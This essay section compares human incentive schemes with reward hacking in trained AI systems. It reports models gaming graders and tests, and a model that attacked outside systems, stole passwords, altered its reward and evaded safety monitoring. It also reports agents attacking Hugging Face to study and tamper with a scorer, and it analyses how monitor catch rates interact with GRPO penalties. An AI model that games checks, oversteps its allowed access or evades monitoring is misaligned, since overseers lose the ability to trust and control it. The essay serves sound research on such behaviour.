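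People usually cope with gaps in their contracts. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and a vase later appears in her path. The contract doesn't cover vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or reputation, or feel guilty. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes knocks the vase over. A fixed penalty for breakages would not fully replace the worker's judgement. She might rightly ignore the vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, but not if the patients considered the vase sacred.

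According to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a robot can fill such gaps only if it can predict which actions a community would condemn and counts that condemnation as a loss. Language models learn from human writing, so they can often make the prediction. The *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes models that cheated on METR's tests although their written reasoning identified this as something users did not want. These models had the relevant norm but gave it too little weight. Norms don't close every gap for people either. Workers in the first laboratory experiment of Sloof and colleagues hid about a third of their mistakes.

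Economists also propose to remedy gaps in contracts by giving ownership to whoever makes the most important decisions that a contract cannot cover. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to giving a robot the true human objective. As an approximation, they suggest that a system for labelling photos on a social network might also earn reward for the network's size, advertising revenue and publicity. An offensive label could harm all of these. But each is another proxy, and it would be hard to tell how much one label affected the company's revenue.

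### Finding the loophole

A worker can read a rule and see how to exploit it. In the Chinese factories, the defect rate rose during the single day or so for which each bonus lasted. A learner that starts with random actions has to stumble on an exploit before training can reinforce it. If each attempt finds the exploit with probability p, the chance of finding it at least once in n attempts is

1 - (1 - p)^n

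Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a particular exploit. A worker who tries something new 20 times a day for 250 days makes 5,000 attempts and has a 39% chance of finding it. A training run that produces 4,096 answers per step makes 409,600 attempts in 100 steps and is almost certain to find it.

A worker who finds a trick has to tell his colleagues before they can use it, but in a training run the same network writes every answer, so a single discovery affects all later ones. If one answer in a group of 16 exploits a loophole and earns 1 while the others earn 0, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.87. In *Steering RL Training*, the models trained without any safeguard found their loophole quickly.

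Human experience can therefore make a rare exploit look less dangerous than it is in training, and it can also suggest exploits that a simple learner will never find. If p, the chance of success on each attempt, is zero, more attempts make no difference. If p is tiny, even a long run may fail, as when Popov and colleagues rewarded a robot arm only for a finished stack and it did not learn to stack.

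Language models are closer to workers because they can read. The model that Jiang and colleagues studied rarely cheated unless told in its instructions that cheating would count as success. In the preliminary work *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that documents from outside the task could also increase or decrease a model's cheating by discussing its tendency to cheat, without demonstrating how.

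Two models can be equally able to find loopholes but differ in how readily they use them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes how researchers trained Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 new types. Both models found about 35% when asked to look for exploits. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A payoff table would not have predicted this difference, because both models faced the same tasks.

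### Effort, risk and the option to quit

Drawing on the multitask model, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest weakening a self-driving car's reward for speed so that a less reliable reward for cooperative driving can have more effect. This works if the designer changes one reward relative to the other, but weakening every reward equally leaves the learner's best policy unchanged. If nothing rewards cooperation, the fastest policy is still best even with a smaller reward for speed.

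Weaker incentives can work when training also penalises the model for changing too much. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective for training language models on human preferences, in which the policy maximises

average reward - β × D

Here D measures how far the policy has moved from a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

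Suppose the reference policy cheats 1% of the time, cheating earns 1, honest answers earn 0 and the penalty weight β is 0.2. The optimal policy then cheats 60% of the time. If the designer halves the reward for cheating, the figure falls to 11%. The penalty for departing from the reference policy corresponds to a worker's disutility of effort, and the reference policy corresponds to what the worker would do on flat pay. Under GRPO, halving all the rewards would have no effect, because GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which would also halve. The designer would have to increase β instead.

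Workers and GRPO also respond differently to risk. The break-even fines in the factory example assume that the worker doesn't mind risk. A smaller fine might be enough for a worker who dislikes risk, because he minds a 10% chance of losing 500 more than a certain loss of 50. GRPO has the opposite bias, because dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a single heavy penalty.

For example, suppose seven of the eight answers in a group are cheats that earn 1, and the eighth is an honest failure that earns 0. A monitor flags each cheat with 10% probability. By the break-even formula, a penalty above 10 makes cheating worse than failing honestly. But in 48% of such groups the monitor flags nothing, and the honest answer gets an advantage of -2.65. When the monitor flags one cheat, the honest answer's advantage is at most 0.38, however large the penalty. On average, its advantage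 stays below -1, so training makes honest answers less likely. In groups like these, a larger penalty can reverse that only if the monitor catches more than about 22% of cheats. An engineer using GRPO may therefore have to improve the monitor, even where an employer could make up for rare audits with heavier fines.

A learner has no career to protect and cannot quit, so the designer doesn't have to make the reward scheme attractive enough to retain the learner. An overly harsh scheme can still produce something like quitting. For example, Jiang and colleagues' model almost stopped submitting programs.

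Designers can also make a learner forget a trick, which employers can't do with workers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an example from the training of the company's AI model Mythos Preview. In February 2026 the model began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the faulty tasks and resumed from an earlier copy of the model.

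This advantage might not last. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss the possibility that a more powerful system would resist a new reward function. Its designer might then have to compensate it for the change, much as an employer pays a worker to accept a new contract. They call this part of their analysis more speculative.

### Turner's objection

A payoff table can predict a worker's behaviour because the worker wants the money. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) objects to assuming that a trained network wants reward in the same way. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it. A network that has received reward for finishing tasks may therefore have learned to finish tasks without learning to care about reward.

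Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without getting reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that mainly value reward. In a note added in 2023, he limited this argument to methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, without planning in a model of the world, such as PPO. GRPO belongs to the same family.

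If Turner is right, a payoff table still helps to predict which behaviour training will strengthen, but it is less useful for predicting what happens when the designer changes the payoffs after training. *Two notions of a goal* points out that people keep learning while they act, unlike a system with a training cut-off. A factory worker may start reporting defects on the day his employer raises the fine, whereas a model that has only learned a habit would behave as before until someone retrained it.

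According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest case is an agent that predicts the reward from each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest. Turner's 2023 note excludes such planners, so the harder dispute is about language models.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) bears on this dispute. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, examined whether a model changes its behaviour when its beliefs about the grader change. They trained two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward a certain coding style while users prefer another. The other read the reverse. The "grader gap" is the first copy's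 rate of using the style minus the second's, so rates of 80% and 20% would give a gap of 60 percentage points. A model that followed the users instead would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this test to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. The gaps stayed near zero when the researchers set users, developers and a fictional EU law against one another. The model's honesty also came to depend on the grader. In one test, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. What it had read about the grader affected whether it kept that promise much more late in training than early on.

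They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat. On one coding style, its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

These results weaken the claim that reward only builds habits. Late in that run, the model reacted to news about grading somewhat as a worker reacts to a memo about bonuses. The experiment does not fully refute Turner, because the researchers' definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases its grader in order to achieve something else. It also provides little evidence about finished products, which go through safety training. Gaming alone does not refute him either because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model that always skips difficult tests may have learned a narrow habit and never reason about reward at all.

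### From cheating on tasks to other misconduct

Workplace studies usually measure the misconduct that a scheme rewards, such as defects or forged records, but a model may also carry what it has learned into new situations. To study this, Qi, Wright and colleagues trained Hacker-Opus, a large Claude model, on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026). Each environment consists of tasks and a way to score them. Models had exploited some of these environments in earlier runs, and reviewers had found loopholes in the others.

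The researchers then placed Hacker-Opus in simulations based on recent security incidents, with another language model imitating the computer systems it tried to use. In one simulation, it was told that it had access to the real internet but that everything outside the test was off limits. It described another organisation's systems as real, then attacked them. In another, it stole passwords, tried to fetch the answer key from outside and attempted to take over the program that scored it. In a third, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered an attack and stopped for ethical reasons, then carried out an attack itself.

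Hacker-Opus would also alter its own reward function, evade safety monitoring and give advice on making bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack in the simulations. Anthropic also tested several of its public models, and none behaved as badly.

Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader, or when bad behaviour would not bring a high score. The researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or pursue reward beyond the current task. Its willingness to do harm had spread widely, but apparently only in pursuit of a high score on the task at hand. This selectiveness also made the misconduct hard to detect with ordinary tests of behaviour.

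Comparing the model before and after training gives good evidence that training on exploitable tasks can cause this spread, but weaker evidence of how much spread to expect from normal training. All 80 environments in the experiment had known loopholes, whereas an April 2026 review found faults of any kind in just over 10% of Anthropic's production environments. The researchers regard the experiment as a plausible picture of training without serious efforts to prevent gaming. They recommend checking environments and transcripts as well as using inoculation prompting.

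Anthropic does not believe that cheating in training is the only cause of such behaviour. When it later examined incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, it could not identify a single root cause.

The closest human result in the earlier studies is the experiment with euro coins, in which students became less punctual because they were monitored, not because they had learned to cheat. A fair comparison would need people who had learned to game one scheme and then faced temptations in unrelated work.

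### What the Hugging Face attackers wanted

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and concluded that the main motive seemed to be to learn how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers.

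The agents had already found a way to generate the codes that were supposed to prove success. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. The investigators understood that OpenAI had not included this check. In a separate summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to understand the scorer so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or access to shared computers and passwords.

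The comparison with people works well here. Like the call-centre employees who responded to the audit rate they could see, the agents responded to the check they expected rather than the one they faced. However, expecting a check led them to study the scorer rather than give up. The simple break-even calculation leaves out this response because it treats the detection rate as fixed.

The finding about motive has limits. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The reasons an agent writes down may also differ from what drives its behaviour. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where noted.

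The table summarises how far predictions from human schemes apply to trained systems.

| Prediction from human schemes | Result | Evidence from trained systems |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding one goal can harm another that competes with it | Carries over | A language model became less accurate as its format and length scores rose |
| Cheating continues if the expected penalty is too small | Carries over | A weak penalty failed even though the monitor recognised the cheating |
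| Agents respond to the checks they expect | Carries over in one incident | OpenAI's agents tried to get around a check that apparently did not exist |
| People report more honestly when reporting costs them nothing | Carries over in a small-scale test | A model admitted most violations when confessing did not affect its main reward |
| An agent can exploit a rule as soon as it reads it | Fails for simple learners, partly holds for language models | Simple learners need to find the exploit by trial, but instructions can prompt a language model to cheat |
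| Weaker incentives reduce gaming | Fails unless something limits how far the policy changes | Halving every reward does not change which policy is best |
| A heavier fine can make up for rare audits | Fails in a calculation for GRPO; untested in training | Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of a heavy penalty |
| Knowing a norm is enough to prevent cheating | Fails | Models have cheated while recognising that users would object |
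| The designer must compensate the agent for new rules | Fails for current training; untested for systems that could resist | Anthropic restored an earlier copy of a model and changed its training |
| Gaming spreads to unrelated misconduct as much as it does in people | Untested | One experiment found wide spread in a model, but no matching human study gives a size to compare |
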